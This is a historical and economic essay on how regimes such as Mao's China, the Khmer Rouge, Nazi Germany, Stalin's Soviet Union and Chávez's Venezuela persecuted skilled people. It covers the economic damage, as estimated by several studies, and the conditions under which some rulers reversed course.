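In the summer of 1966, students who called themselves Red Guards beat and humiliated their teachers in schools across China. Wang Youqin's *1966：学生打老师的革命* ("1966: The Revolution of Students Beating Teachers", 1995) notes that the press praised the Red Guards every day that August without mentioning the violence or the deaths.

Red Guards and other rebels also took over the Chinese Academy of Sciences and stopped almost all its research. Zuoyue Wang reports in *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (2010) that they attacked 131 of the academy's 170 senior scientists in the Beijing area. Across the academy, 106 scientists died as a result of political repression. By 1969 many of the survivors were doing manual work in the countryside, as many victims of the Anti-Rightist Campaign had done a decade earlier.

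Scientists trained abroad were in particular danger, because accusers assumed that anyone returning from abroad was a spy. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's article *文革有多少位留美归国的科学家不堪受辱而自杀* (2012) names eight scientists who returned from the United States in the 1950s and killed themselves during the Cultural Revolution. Two of them worked at the academy's Institute of Mechanics. Its founding director, Qian Xuesen, had also returned from the United States, but he led the missile programme and survived.

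The wider economy suffered too. By official figures, industrial output fell by about 14% in 1967 and another 5% in 1968, and steel output dropped from about 15 million tons in 1966 to 9 million in 1968. Fighting between factions in the factories and on the railways caused much of the decline. The government cancelled the university entrance examinations in 1966 and did not hold them again until 1977. The CIA's *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community During the Cultural Revolution* found that the number of publications listed for subscription inside China fell from 650 in 1966 to 58 in 1968.

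### Military control and the protection list

Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the defence science commission, had been shielding weapons scientists for years. During the famine he persuaded military units to send them food. In 1961 he drew up a party policy, known as the Fourteen Points, that guaranteed scientists five days of research in a six-day working week.

When the Cultural Revolution reached the academy, Nie and Premier Zhou Enlai moved the academy's defence-related institutes to Nie's commission. In 1966 these 47 institutes had employed 11,328 scientists and engineers, or 46% of the total at the academy, which was the country's main research organisation. The group that China's leaders wanted to keep at work was therefore large.

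Military control did not keep the scientists safe. The ministry that built missiles split into warring factions, and on 8 June 1968 members of one faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, a metallurgist with a doctorate from Birmingham who directed the missile programme's materials research.

According to Zuoyue Wang, Zhou ordered armed guards for several hundred scientists and engineers only after this. In *China's space development history* (2014), Erickson writes that Zhou told the military committee in charge of the missile ministry to list the experts who should have state protection. Erickson also quotes a biography of Qian that puts him among only 50 top scientists protected in Beijing. Both numbers may be right if the smaller one covers only the most senior people in the capital. Zhou had drawn up a list of senior officials to protect in August 1966, almost two years before he ordered protection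 for the weapons scientists.

The guards came too late for Yao, and the wider effort did not save Zhao Jiuzhang, a geophysicist who had led the academy's satellite project since 1958. He killed himself in October 1968, four months after Yao's death, after repeated persecution. The satellite went into orbit eighteen months later, so the programme evidently could continue without him. Leaders who protect people only for their usefulness may stop protecting those who have already done most of their essential work.

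The protectors were not secure themselves. Maoist rebels attacked Nie between 1967 and 1969 for his "blind trust" in experts. In a self-criticism to Mao, Nie confessed that he had done more to encourage scientists than "to educate and criticize them". Zhou kept his position, partly by joining in the persecution. The historian Michael Schoenhals found that Zhou personally took charge of persecuting top party members, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zhou Enlai's dark secret*. Zhou therefore tried to keep the purge away from people he thought the state needed rather than oppose it as a whole, as this explanation would predict.

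### What the protected programmes achieved

China's early weapons successes during the Cultural Revolution rested on work done before it. In October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across its own territory, and it tested a hydrogen bomb the following June. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* dates the decision to hold the missile test to 11 March 1966, before the turmoil began. A programme close to its goal can survive a year or two of disorder more easily than one that has just started.

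The satellite is a better test, because full development began only in November 1966, when the Cultural Revolution was already under way. The plan of April 1965 had called for a launch in 1970 or 1971, and in May 1966 Qian and his colleagues set a deadline of the end of 1970. The satellite flew in April 1970 and weighed more than the first satellites of the Soviet Union, the United States, France and Japan combined. Those targets make doubtful the defence science commission's official history, which claims that China could have launched it by the end of 1968 without the Cultural Revolution. China's official histories also date from after Mao's death, when the country's leaders had good reason to blame delays on his radical allies, whom they had defeated.

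The longer projects did worse:

| Project | Start | Outcome | Trouble reported in Erickson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and its launch rocket | 1965 plan, development from 1966 | Launched in 1970 | Work almost stopped at times between 1968 and 1970 |
| DF-5 intercontinental missile | Plan approved in 1965 | Full-range flight in 1980 | Most of the scientists sent to the countryside for a time; partial failures in 1971, 1972 and 1973 |
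| JL-1 submarine missile | Development from 1967 | Passed its final tests in 1988 | Production of motors stopped repeatedly; an explosion in 1974 |

The Cultural Revolution was one of several causes of these delays. The submarine missile used solid fuel, for which China had no foreign model, and planners had set unrealistic targets in 1967. But a project that began in 1965 and ran for fifteen years needed far more new parts, tests and staff than one nearly finished in 1966, so it was more exposed to disruption outside its own laboratories.

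China's aircraft industry is the nearest thing to a comparison group. It needed many of the same skills as the missile programme but lacked such powerful patrons, and Erickson describes "utter devastation" there. This suggests protection made a large difference. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, though, because the missile programme had been getting more money and better staff than the aircraft industry since before 1966.

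### A refinery in a cave

Outside the protected programmes, engineers who kept their jobs could still lose the power to stop an obvious mistake. One of the Chinese technicians who later worked in Cambodia told Mertha that during the Cultural Revolution they no longer counted as technicians, only as "service workers".

In 1965 the government approved an expansion of the Changling oil refinery in Hunan province. After the Cultural Revolution began, officials worried that American aircraft might bomb the refinery if the Vietnam War spread to China, so they decided to build it inside a cave, with a network of tunnels. Crude oil gives off flammable vapour, so a disaster in a confined space was close to certain. The engineers knew this but could do nothing about it.

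After a fire broke out on 1 June 1967, the engineers could point to an actual accident, and they took their case to the State Council, China's cabinet. It rejected the cave after almost a year of argument. Mertha heard the story in a single interview more than forty years later, so the details may be unreliable. But it describes damage that a count of dead or exiled specialists would not include. China still had people who knew how to build a safe refinery, but for a time it could not use their knowledge.

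### Suppliers and successors

Missile scientists with bodyguards still depended on people who had no such protection. More than 500 organisations worked on the rocket that launched China's 1970 satellite, and most of them were outside the missile ministry.

Suppose, as in Kremer's model, that a rocket depends on ten linked tasks. If each is done right 99% of the time, the rocket achieves about 90% of its full value. If the government protects the six tasks inside the missile ministry but quality at the four suppliers doing the rest drops to 80%, the rocket achieves only 39% of full value, even though every protected scientist works as well as before. Protecting two of the suppliers as well, and restoring their quality, raises that to 59%.

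Zhou protected work on the satellite's rocket in much the same way, ordering 3,456 people in 29 departments to stay at their posts. The government sent special letters to demand urgent supplies, and Marshal Ye Jianying issued "Special Passports" so that trains carrying missiles could get through. For the launch, regional commanders posted several hundred thousand militiamen along the telephone lines, day and night. China could hardly have protected its whole industry this way.

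Even so, the protection had gaps. Erickson reports that workers at China's nuclear bases suffered from malnutrition, and that some workers improvised radiation monitors, which were dangerously ineffective. In the space industry, radicals abolished rules, and technical records disappeared. Product quality fell, and large tests failed repeatedly. This evidence shows where the damage occurred but not how large it was, because nobody has separated the failures caused by poor supplies from those that happen in any new rocket programme.

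The lack of students did harm more slowly. Before the Cultural Revolution, universities last admitted students through the normal examinations in 1965, and the next group did not start until early 1978. From 1970 universities took some workers, peasants and soldiers on political recommendation, usually for shorter courses. Laboratories therefore had to wait until 1982 for graduates chosen by examination and trained for a full four years. Erickson quotes an official history that blames the closed schools for "a serious shortage of successors" among the space industry's technical staff.

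The 1970 satellite could not have revealed this shortage, because its builders had trained before 1966. Stalin's weapons programmes were less exposed to such a shortage, because Soviet institutes kept training new engineers even as his police arrested experienced ones. In China, the older scientists who survived had to wait more than a decade for a normal supply of students.

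## How much of the economic damage came from lost skills

China's space programme ran short of young engineers because the universities had closed, so lost training clearly did some of the harm there. The effect of lost skills on a whole economy is harder to isolate, because a regime that persecutes educated people often also fights wars, starves villages and gives bad orders. It may also kill so many people that output falls because there are fewer workers. If lost skills did little of the damage, the Khmer Rouge were less wrong to think they could do without trained people, and Stalin's faith in new graduates looks more reasonable.

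Economists have tried to isolate the effect of lost skills by comparing places or companies that lost many skilled people with similar ones that lost few. Most find damage that lasted for decades, or at least for as long as their data run. The damage was usually moderate, such as a company's share price being lower by a tenth or four more households in every hundred being poor.

### Villages on either side of a Cambodian road

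When the Khmer Rouge divided Cambodia into zones, they used National Road 4, which runs from Phnom Penh to the coast, as the border between the zones of two rival commanders. Ta Mok, a brutal Pol Pot loyalist, ruled the villages on one side, and Chou Chet, known as Sy, ruled those on the other. They had shared a command during the civil war and fell out over Mok's executions. Sy was willing to re-educate soldiers of the old government and let some non-peasants help run cooperatives. A former district chief recalled that Sy asked him to plant 1,000 hectares of rice if there was enough water, but set no fixed target if there wasn't.

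The political scientist Donald Grasse compared these villages using a method called regression discontinuity. It works where a sharp cut-off treats nearly identical cases differently. If a school gives a scholarship to every pupil who scores 70 or more, pupils with 69 and 71 are almost equally able, so a large gap between them years later probably comes from the scholarship. In Cambodia the cut-off was the road. In simplified form:

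village poverty = *a* + *g* × (1 in Mok's zone, 0 in Sy's) + a smooth trend in distance from the road

The trend accounts for anything that changes gradually across the countryside, such as soil quality. *g* measures how much poverty jumps at the road.

In a 2011 government survey, roughly 24% of households on Mok's side were poor, compared with 20% on the other side. The gap was a little under half the typical variation between villages (about 0.42 standard deviations). In 1998, the adult literacy rate was about 8 percentage points lower on Mok's side. People who had finished school before 1975 had similar schooling on both sides, but those aged 12 to 17 that year had less schooling on Mok's side.

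Grasse also looked at National Road 3, which had Mok's zone on both sides, and found no jump there. This makes it less likely that roads in general cause such gaps. The land on the two sides of National Road 4 was similar, but no one can properly compare the villages' earlier wealth because the Khmer Rouge destroyed the detailed records of the 1962 census.

The main weakness of the comparison is that Mok's rule differed from Sy's in more than the killing of educated people. Refugees from Mok's zone reported that city people got smaller rations, and hunger can also hold back a child's schooling and later earnings. Grasse believes the villages fell into a poverty trap, in which parents with little education earn too little to keep their children healthy and in school. He found no differences in land disputes, trust between neighbours or access to schools that would otherwise explain the gap.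 Lost education is therefore a plausible cause, but the comparison does not measure how many teachers or other skilled people each village lost.

### German scientists and managers

Nazi Germany offers a more direct test, because researchers know which institutions lost which people. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared science departments that lost staff to Nazi dismissals of Jewish and politically unwanted scientists with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombs. Losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its physical capital. Departments later recovered from the damage to their physical capital, but the effect of losing scientists persisted in the long run.

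This is good evidence that skilled people were harder to replace than laboratories. But a tenth of the staff and a tenth of the buildings may not have been worth the same amount, so the fourfold difference does not show that a mark spent on scientists achieved four times as much as one spent on buildings. Research also depends unusually heavily on a few talented people, so a textile mill might suffer less from losing the same share of its staff. Many of the dismissed scientists went on working abroad, so the world lost less research than their old departments did.

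*Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) studied 655 companies listed on the Berlin Stock Exchange. In 1932 people of Jewish origin held 15.8% of the senior posts in these companies, though Jews made up 0.8% of the population. No law explicitly forced private firms to dismiss them before 1938, but about a third had lost their posts by the end of 1933 and almost all by 1938.

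The average company that had employed Jewish managers lost 22% of its senior managers. Its share price fell by about 10% relative to companies that had employed no Jewish managers, and had not recovered by 1943, when the data end. Dividends fell by about 7.5%.

Government hostility does not seem to explain why these companies' share prices fell, because Huber and colleagues found a similar effect among companies the Nazis favoured. Shares in companies that the public thought of as "Jewish" also followed a different pattern. They fell only after 1935 and had recovered by 1943, once non-Jews had taken the companies over.

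Share prices fell only at companies where the Jewish managers had made up a large share of the university-educated managers or had provided a large share of the links to other firms. Losing experienced managers did not have the same effect. This is some evidence against the view that tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to replace, at least for senior managers, though it may be different for factory workers.

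The companies' total market value fell by an amount equal to 1.8% of Germany's annual gross national product. Share prices reflect many years of expected profits, so this does not mean that German output fell by 1.8% every year. Huber and colleagues assumed that companies without Jewish managers neither gained nor lost. Germany as a whole would have lost less if those companies had picked up their rivals' orders. Huber and colleagues looked for such gains within regions and industries and did not find them. Their total leaves out unlisted firms, hospitals and universities, so the full loss was probably higher.

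### Russian cities and Chinese counties

Studies of whole cities and counties find larger or longer-lasting effects, but give weaker evidence about the cause. Before the German invasion, more than 67% of Jews in Russia had white-collar jobs, compared with about 15% of other people. In the occupied areas with the largest Jewish communities, 68% of doctors were Jewish. In *Social Structure and Development*, Acemoglu, Hassan and Robinson asked whether places where the Germans murdered a larger part of this middle class did worse afterwards.

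By one estimate, an occupied Soviet city with an average Jewish population would have been about 14% larger in 1989 if the Germans had never occupied it. The murders alone cannot account for a gap that large, and the gap grew over time. Soviet planning may have widened it, because planners allocated resources partly according to what a city already produced, so a city that fell behind could keep getting less.

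Acemoglu and colleagues warn that their evidence is a correlation and that some other feature of these cities may be responsible. The size of the effect is a reason to take that warning seriously. But they also cite research on Japan and Vietnam that found no lasting effects from general wartime population losses. If that contrast is real, the lasting damage depends on who a place loses as well as how many. However, the Russian Jews included doctors, clerks and traders, so the comparison cannot show whether their skills or their position in local society mattered more.

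*The price of persecution* (Zeng and Eisenman, 2018) found that Chinese counties that persecuted more intellectuals in the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957–1958 were less productive decades later, until at least 2000. It attributes this to the loss of already scarce human capital. An earlier paper, *The long-run impact of China's "anti-rightist campaign" on human capital* (Zeng, 2012), traced much of the harm to the persecution of schoolteachers, which left people in those counties with less education.

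The famine is an obvious rival cause. The purge seems to have made it deadlier, as He and Wu found, so a county could be poor in 2000 partly because so many of its people had starved. Zeng's thesis addresses a different problem, that counties that were already badly run may have persecuted more people. It uses an instrumental variable, relying only on differences in the purge that some outside factor predicts. Even if this method works perfectly, it estimates the total effect of the purge, including any that came through the famine.

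### When the police moved skilled people instead of killing them

*Enemies of the People* (Toews and Vézina, 2025) seems to find an economic gain instead of damage. It compares the areas around former Soviet labour camps. Areas where "enemies of the people" made up a larger share of the prisoners are richer today. The police put this label on engineers, professors and other educated people, as well as on better-off peasants. *The Gulags and the intelligentsia* (2025), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that wages in these areas are 22% higher, profits per employee 14% higher and night-time light 46% brighter.

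In a 2020 draft, Toews and Vézina compared a camp where 19% of prisoners were "enemies", the average in 1952, with one where 47% were. The police seem to have distributed "enemies" among the camps for political reasons, and neither a camp's work nor its geography predicted its share of them. Many prisoners stayed nearby after their release. In a 2016 survey, people with a grandparent or other relative sent to the camps for political reasons had more education than others and were more likely to live near camps that had held many "enemies".

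These results are compatible with the German and Cambodian ones, because moving a skilled person takes skill from one place and adds it to another. Suppose each engineer adds 1% to a town's output, and the police arrest four engineers in Leningrad, shoot one and send three to a camp town in the Urals. Leningrad loses 4% and the camp town gains 3%. Comparing the camp town with one that received no engineers would show only the gain, although the country has lost one engineer and, for some years, most of the work the other three could have done. Hornung's study of the Huguenots measured the same kind of gain in Prussian towns.

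Soviet authorities convicted about 3.78 million people of counter-revolutionary crimes between 1921 and 1953 and executed about 643,000 of them, or 17%. The people they executed did not make any town richer. Toews and Vézina say they did not measure the camps' effect on the economy as a whole.

Moving people does not always preserve their skills. Yoon's *The Long-Run Impact of Forced Migration* uses Cambodia's 1998 census to study people who moved between 1965 and 1980 and then stayed where they were. Some of them moved, after the Khmer Rouge took power, to districts that became killing sites. They were more likely than others to end up in service jobs instead of farming, but the younger ones had less schooling, and so did the migrants' descendants. Few children could get an education under the Khmer Rouge, whereas Soviet schools stayed open, so an exiled professor's children could still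 be educated. Yoon's sample leaves out everyone who went home after 1979, and they may have been the best educated.

### Cambodia without the killings

All these studies compare one part of a country with another. To estimate the effect on a whole country, Chheang (2025), in *Three Essays on Cambodia’s Post-Genocide Development*, simulated how Cambodia would have developed if the killings had never happened. The simulation first works out how many people of each age there would have been, and then how much they would have produced:

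output = capital^0.3 × labour^0.6 × land^0.1

The model treats skilled workers as more productive than unskilled ones. A skilled parent's child has a 30% chance of becoming skilled, compared with 10% for an unskilled parent's child, so killing skilled adults also reduces the number of skilled people in the next generation. Comparing the results with a run in which everyone is equally productive shows how much the lost skills matter.

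| Version of the model | Actual output in 2010, compared with no killings | Output per head |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers more productive | 14.7% lower | 1.6% lower |
| All workers equally productive | 13.6% lower | 0.4% lower |
| All equally productive, and no capital | 13.0% lower | 0.3% higher |

In this model, the smaller population accounts for nearly all the lost output in 2010, and lost skills account for only about one percentage point of it. Until about 1990, output per head was higher than it would have been without the killings, because the survivors had more land and capital each. Chaney and Hornbeck found something similar in Valencia after the expulsion of the Moriscos.

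The effect of skill is small partly because of the model's assumptions. Chheang assumed that unskilled workers could replace skilled ones almost perfectly, nearly the opposite of Kremer's chain of linked tasks. Making substitution harder, both between skill levels and between age groups, roughly doubles the loss per head to 3.2%. The simulation also cuts skilled adults' chance of survival by only a quarter relative to the average, far milder than what happened to Cambodia's doctors. And because the model has no technical progress, a shortage of engineers cannot slow the adoption of new machines. The result is best read as an estimate of the damage from losing ordinary educated workers, and is little guide to the damage from losing nearly all the specialists in one field.

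### Venezuela's oil workers

Venezuela dismissed much of the skilled workforce in a single industry, without mass killing. In December 2002, managers and workers at the state oil company, PDVSA, joined a general strike meant to force President Hugo Chávez from office. Over the next few months, Chávez dismissed about 18,000 of them, nearly half the company's staff and a larger share of its managers and engineers.

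Venezuela's oil output fell from about 3 million barrels a day in November 2002 to well under 1 million in January 2003. By the middle of 2003 it had recovered to roughly 2.5 million. The lowest output doesn't measure the effect of the dismissals, because the strikers had shut down the fields. The quick recovery shows that the remaining staff, with some retired workers and contractors, could restart most of the wells.

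Venezuela's oil output never returned to its earlier level for long, and by 2020 it was only about half a million barrels a day. The loss of the dismissed engineers probably contributed, since old fields decline quickly unless someone keeps drilling and repairing wells. But the government also spent oil revenue that the state oil company needed for investment, and in 2007 it took control of projects run by foreign firms. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and American sanctions followed. Many more workers left as inflation destroyed the value of their wages. The later decline had so many causes that the dismissals better explain the gap in 2003, when output settled about half a million barrels a day below its old level. Even that gap may partly reflect wells damaged by the shutdown.

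### Why a total collapse is harder to measure

Comparisons within a country miss any damage that affects every place equally. When the Khmer Rouge killed doctors and abolished money, villages on both sides of National Road 4 suffered. In the equation for the road, that damage is part of *a*, the level of poverty common to both sides, and *g* measures only the extra harm from living under Mok. The dispute between Katz and Manning over Stalin's purges involves the same problem, because the purges reached nearly every branch of industry in the same year.

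Places that lose skilled people can also recruit replacements from places that have not. A Berlin company could replace a Jewish director with someone from another firm, though not someone as good, and a Cambodian village could eventually get a teacher from the other side of the road. A country that has lost nearly all its specialists has to recruit abroad or wait for its own students to graduate.

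Scaling up from small losses is also unreliable. Losing 22% of its managers lowered a German company's share price by about 10%. At that rate, losing all of them would lower it by about 45%, but a company with no managers is unlikely to keep more than half its value. If Kremer is right that the effects of different tasks on output multiply, each further loss may do more damage than these studies suggest, until there is little output left to lose.

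How long the damage lasted is better established than how large it was. The German companies' share prices stayed low for at least ten years, and the Cambodian villages were still poorer after more than thirty. Neither study covers a long enough period to show the gap closing. The best evidence on the sudden loss of almost everyone with a particular skill still comes from single workplaces, such as the refinery at Kampong Som, where causes are hardest to separate.

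## Which regimes reversed course, and what made them do it

A country can take decades to replace its skilled people, so it matters how early a ruler stops destroying them. Some rulers stopped, and Stalin did so twice. But the change usually came long after the first warnings, and the people who ordered it rarely admitted a mistake.

A reversal here means a regime's own decision, while still in power, to stop destroying skilled people or to bring them back. Heng Samrin's government put Cambodia's surviving doctors back to work in 1979, but this was not a reversal because the Vietnamese army had just driven out the Khmer Rouge. China is harder to classify because the Communist Party abolished university entrance exams in 1966 and restored them in 1977, after Mao's death. This counts as a reversal because the same regime was still in power, although Mao himself mostly did not change course.

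| Case | Early warning | Reversal | Likely trigger | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispaniola | 1511, a friar's sermon | Laws of 1512, inquiry of 1517 | Protests by friars | Colonists kept their forced workers |
| Spain, Moriscos | 1609, nobles' protest | None | | |
| France, Huguenots | 1688–1689, Vauban | None under Louis XIV | | Legal status in 1787 |
| Soviet Union, old engineers | 1928, Stalin's own complaint about new graduates | June 1931 | Too few engineers, coal and steel lagging | Fewer arrests until 1936 |
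| Soviet Union, Great Terror | Early 1937, the heavy industry commissions | November 1938 | Unclear | Mass arrests ended, some prisoners freed |
| Germany, Soviet prisoners | Summer 1941, labour officials | October 1941 | A longer war and too few workers | Better treatment for survivors in 1942 |
| Germany, Jewish workers | Autumn 1941, the army | None, only delays | | |
| China, after the 1957 purge | 1959, Peng Dehuai | 1961–1962 | Famine | Undone in 1966 |
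| China, Cultural Revolution | February 1967, senior leaders | Partly from 1972, fully from 1977 | Mao's death | Exams restored, most victims cleared |
| Cambodia | Mid-1977, the party's own review | At most a small recall in 1978 | War with Vietnam | Overthrown in January 1979 |

### Stalin's speech of June 1931

In February 1931 Stalin was still urging Communist managers to become technical experts themselves, in *The Tasks of Business Executives* (1931). Four months later, in *New Conditions — New Tasks in Economic Construction* (1931), he replaced a policy of "routing" engineers trained under the tsar with one of "enlisting them and showing solicitude for them". He called it "stupid and unwise" to treat nearly every one of these engineers as an undetected criminal.

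Stalin claimed that the most skilled engineers had been "infected with the disease of wrecking" two years earlier, but that many had changed their views since the government defeated the capitalists and solved its grain problems. His explanation is unconvincing because the sabotage plots were largely police inventions, and millions of people were starving within two years of his boast about record grain exports.

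Other parts of the speech suggest a more practical motive. Output in some industries had risen by 40–50% over the previous year, but in coal, iron and steel it had risen by 6–10% or less. New mines and steelworks in the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia would need three to five times as many engineers and managers. Stalin also wanted higher pay for skilled workers, because many factories were losing at least 30–40% of their staff every six months. The gentler treatment of engineers was therefore part of a wider effort to keep skilled people in their jobs. *Secret Meeting in the Central Committee of the CPSU (b)* (Feldman, 2024) also treats the closed meeting of 22–23 June, where Stalin gave the speech, as a search for a new economic course.

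Stalin took no blame and said that the government had always considered "expert-baiting" harmful and disgraceful. His exiled rival Leon Trotsky complained that Stalin was blaming the people who had carried out his orders (Trotsky 1931, *A New Zig-zag and the New Dangers*).

In July the Politburo, the party's top committee, restricted arrests of specialists made without the consent of their ministry. But Stalin had also said that wreckers would exist as long as social classes did, which left him free to resume the arrests. In April 1933 the government tried British and Soviet engineers together for sabotaging power stations, though the court passed no death sentences.

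### The end of the mass arrests in 1938

On 17 November 1938 Stalin and Molotov signed the Politburo decree *On Arrests, Supervision by the Procuracy and the Conduct of Investigations*. It banned mass arrests, required the police to get approval from a court or prosecutor for each arrest, and abolished the troikas, panels of three officials who had sentenced people without a proper trial.

Stalin and Molotov praised the NKVD for crushing the country's enemies, and blamed its forged cases on other enemies who had supposedly joined the police. They did not mention lost managers or falling output. They may have had unstated economic reasons for ending the purge, but the timing does not suggest an emergency, since the state's ability to plan had already begun to recover that year. Stalin may have thought that the purge had achieved its purpose, or that the police had become too powerful.

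The change was nevertheless real. Recorded executions for political crimes fell from more than 300,000 in 1938 to under 3,000 in 1939, though releases came more slowly. In *Letter from Prosecutors to Zhdanov* (1938), prosecutors complained to a senior party leader that Lavrenty Beria, the new head of the NKVD, was obstructing the release of innocent people to protect the reputation of the police. The English translation dates the letter to October 1938, but it describes Yezhov's time in charge as over, so the prosecutors probably wrote it a year later.

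By May 1940 the Red Army had taken back roughly a third of the about 34,000 officers it had discharged in 1937–1938. They included Konstantin Rokossovsky, later one of its most successful commanders, whom the police released in March 1940, just after a costly war with Finland. The police arrested Boris Vannikov, the former armaments minister, in June 1941. After Germany invaded, Stalin had him write proposals for arms production while he was in prison, and freed him within weeks. Stalin was still having useful people arrested, but he could quickly bring back those who had survived.

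### Soviet prisoners in Germany

Germany reversed course sooner than the Soviet Union had, but its Soviet prisoners were dying so fast that the decision came too late for most of them. *Racism versus Pragmatism* (Keller, 2004) describes how labour officials and employers asked for Soviet prisoners as soon as the invasion began. In August 1941 Hitler stopped sending them to Germany and allowed only 120,000 to work there.

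On 31 October, with the quick victory he had expected out of reach, Hitler ordered the large-scale use of Russian prisoners as workers and accepted that they would need adequate food. Employers were still pressing for this. Nine days earlier, according to a letter in the Mazal Library, Carl Krauch, who oversaw chemical production for the government, had proposed using the prisoners in arms factories. But officials had been making similar requests for months, so the military setback probably mattered more than Krauch's argument.

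Hermann Göring, who ran the government's economic planning, passed on the decision a week later. According to *Notes on outlines laid down by the Reichsmarschall* (1941), he wanted officials to act fast because the supply of prisoners was shrinking every day, and he suggested feeding the prisoners cats and horses.

In mid-November 1941, 225,000 Soviet prisoners were working in Germany, and another 165,000 in camps there were unfit for work. Typhus then closed the camps, and by February 1942 only 150,000 prisoners were working. The Volkswagen factory had received 835 prisoners, of whom 30 were working. In the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Allocation of Soviet prisoners of war*, a labour official in Dortmund said he had not yet convened his commission on prisoner labour because he thought it might have more members than there were prisoners to allocate.

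The same official reported that typhus had recently been killing 15,000 prisoners a day. If so, this was probably a peak. USHMM's *Labor Deployment of Soviet Prisoners of War* puts deaths in November and December 1941, after Hitler had decided that Germany needed the prisoners, at about 400,000, or about 6,600 a day.

His order had not provided the extra food. Officials raised the rations of prisoners who worked but cut those of prisoners who could not, which Keller calls essentially a death sentence for the weak. In December the army advised employers and camp commanders on restoring starved men to health. It told them to serve the hot meal in two halves, heat the barracks and start with light work, but said that the ration could not go up. New rules in March 1942 lifted the remaining restrictions on using Soviet prisoners, and their treatment began to improve. By then nearly half of the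 500,000 prisoners brought to Germany had died.

The reversal did not extend to Jews. In December 1941 the armaments inspector in Ukraine sent Berlin a report by the economist Peter-Heinz Seraphim. Seraphim pointed out that Germany was shooting the Jews, letting prisoners die and starving the cities, and asked, "Who in all the world is then supposed to produce economic values here?" The inspector sent the report privately because he expected no results from official channels.

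### The Laws of Burgos and the Jeronymite inquiry

Friars started the argument that led Spain to regulate forced labour on Hispaniola. In a sermon in December 1511, the Dominican Antonio de Montesinos asked the colonists whether the Taíno were not also men. Seed (2009), in *‘Are These Not Also Men?’*, traces four decades of political controversy to that question.

King Ferdinand's government issued *The Laws of Burgos* on 27 December 1512. After five months of mining, workers were to have forty days' rest, when they could plant their own food. Anyone who sent a worker to the mines during that time owed a fine of half a gold peso. For every fifty people, a colonist had to provide four houses and have 5,000 mounds of cassava and yams planted.

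These rules addressed causes of death, including hunger and exhaustion. But colonists kept their encomiendas, and the Crown ordered the Taíno to move next to Spanish estates. Officials were to burn the old houses so that nobody would go back. The king's advisers hoped the move would spare people long journeys and save lives, but they mainly wanted to convert the Taíno, whom they accused of idleness. Leaving established fields was dangerous for people who already had too little food.

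After Ferdinand died in January 1516, Cardinal Cisneros, regent of Castile, sent three Jeronymite friars to the island. Their order was contemplative, with close ties to the Crown and little presence in the Americas (Arquero Caballero, 2023, *La participación de los frailes jerónimos en la evangelización de América*), so they had no obvious stake in the colony. Cisneros's instructions to them, *Instrucciones dadas a los padres de la Orden de San Jerónimo*, set out a programme to end the colonists' abuses.

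In 1517 the friars asked witnesses seven questions, including whether the Taíno could live in freedom like labourers in Castile. *Estudio lingüístico de la Información de los Jerónimos (1517)* quotes their instructions to choose trustworthy people with experience of native affairs. In practice, they relied heavily on colonists who lived off forced labour. Nearly all of them said the Taíno could not, according to *Interrogatorio de los Jeronimos* (2024).

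The friars moved some of the Taíno into new villages anyway, but smallpox arrived at the end of 1518. Cisneros, the friars' patron, had died a year earlier. The friars had left the island by the time its new bishop arrived, and the Academia Dominicana de la Historia describes the economy at that point as still entirely dependent on native labour. The Crown did not order an end to forced service by the surviving native people of Hispaniola until 1542.

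### China before and after Mao's death

China had reversed course once before the Cultural Revolution. In 1961, after the worst of the famine, the party promised scientists time for research. The following year Chen Yi, the foreign minister, told a conference in Guangzhou that the party should stop calling intellectuals "bourgeois". Mao never fully accepted this, and in 1966 he turned on intellectuals again.

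In February 1967 several marshals and deputy premiers protested to Mao's allies about the attacks on experienced officials, but Mao sided with his allies. He became more flexible after Lin Biao, his chosen successor, died fleeing the country in 1971. Zhou Enlai brought back some scientists and encouraged basic research, and in 1973 Mao recalled Deng Xiaoping, a senior leader he had purged.

China's early steps to reverse course were easy to undo. Colleges tried to test applicants' knowledge in 1973, but one candidate, Zhang Tiesheng, handed in a nearly blank science paper with a letter complaining that he had been too busy farming to study. The press made him a hero, and the attempt to restore academic standards collapsed. Mao purged Deng Xiaoping again in April 1976.

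Mao died in September 1976, and within a month his successors had arrested his closest radical allies. Deng returned to office in July 1977. In August he met scientists and teachers, who urged him to bring back the university entrance exams. About 5.7 million people took them that winter, competing for some 273,000 places. From 1978 the party also cleared most of the people it had labelled rightists in 1957. The new leaders needed trained people, and many of them had been purged themselves.

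### Cambodia and France

The Khmer Rouge may have begun to change course in 1978. In June the party offered leniency to some people it accused of working for foreign spies. Survivors also describe a small technical school in Phnom Penh and efforts to find educated people in the countryside. No reliable record shows how many returned, and some who had survived by hiding their education feared a trap. The party was fighting Vietnam and was short of people it trusted. It was still killing prisoners at S-21 when the Vietnamese army arrived.

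Louis XIV wanted the refugees' skills back, but he offered to return property only to Huguenots who came home and became Catholics. He kept his policy for 26 years after Vauban's memorandum. In 1787, when everyone who had fled in 1685 was dead, Louis XVI let Protestants register births, marriages and deaths without a Catholic priest, though they still could not worship in public.

### Testing the possible triggers

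Production visibly failed before the Soviet Union reversed course in 1931 and before China did in 1961. But when Soviet industry slowed sharply in 1937, the arrests continued for more than a year. Cambodia's regime made no clear change of policy while its people starved, and Chávez did not rehire Venezuela's oil engineers.

War pushed some rulers towards reversing course and others away from it, because it makes skilled people more useful but also makes a suspicious ruler more afraid of them. USHMM's *Forced Labor Soviet POWs January 1942 through May 1945* attributes the better treatment of Soviet prisoners to the stalled campaign and the need for labour. Stalin, however, had people arrested in 1937 partly because he expected a war, and Louis XIV did not change his policy while fighting most of Europe.

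A leader's death was decisive in China and also helped on Hispaniola, where Cisneros sent the friars only after Ferdinand died. But Stalin ordered both of his reversals himself, and French Protestants did not gain legal status until 72 years after Louis XIV died.

The evidence that inquiries made regimes reverse course is weaker. The Jeronymites mostly questioned people who profited from forced labour, and the heavy industry commissions of 1937 found the truth but did not stop the arrests. Deng's meeting in August 1977 led to action, but he already wanted the universities to improve.

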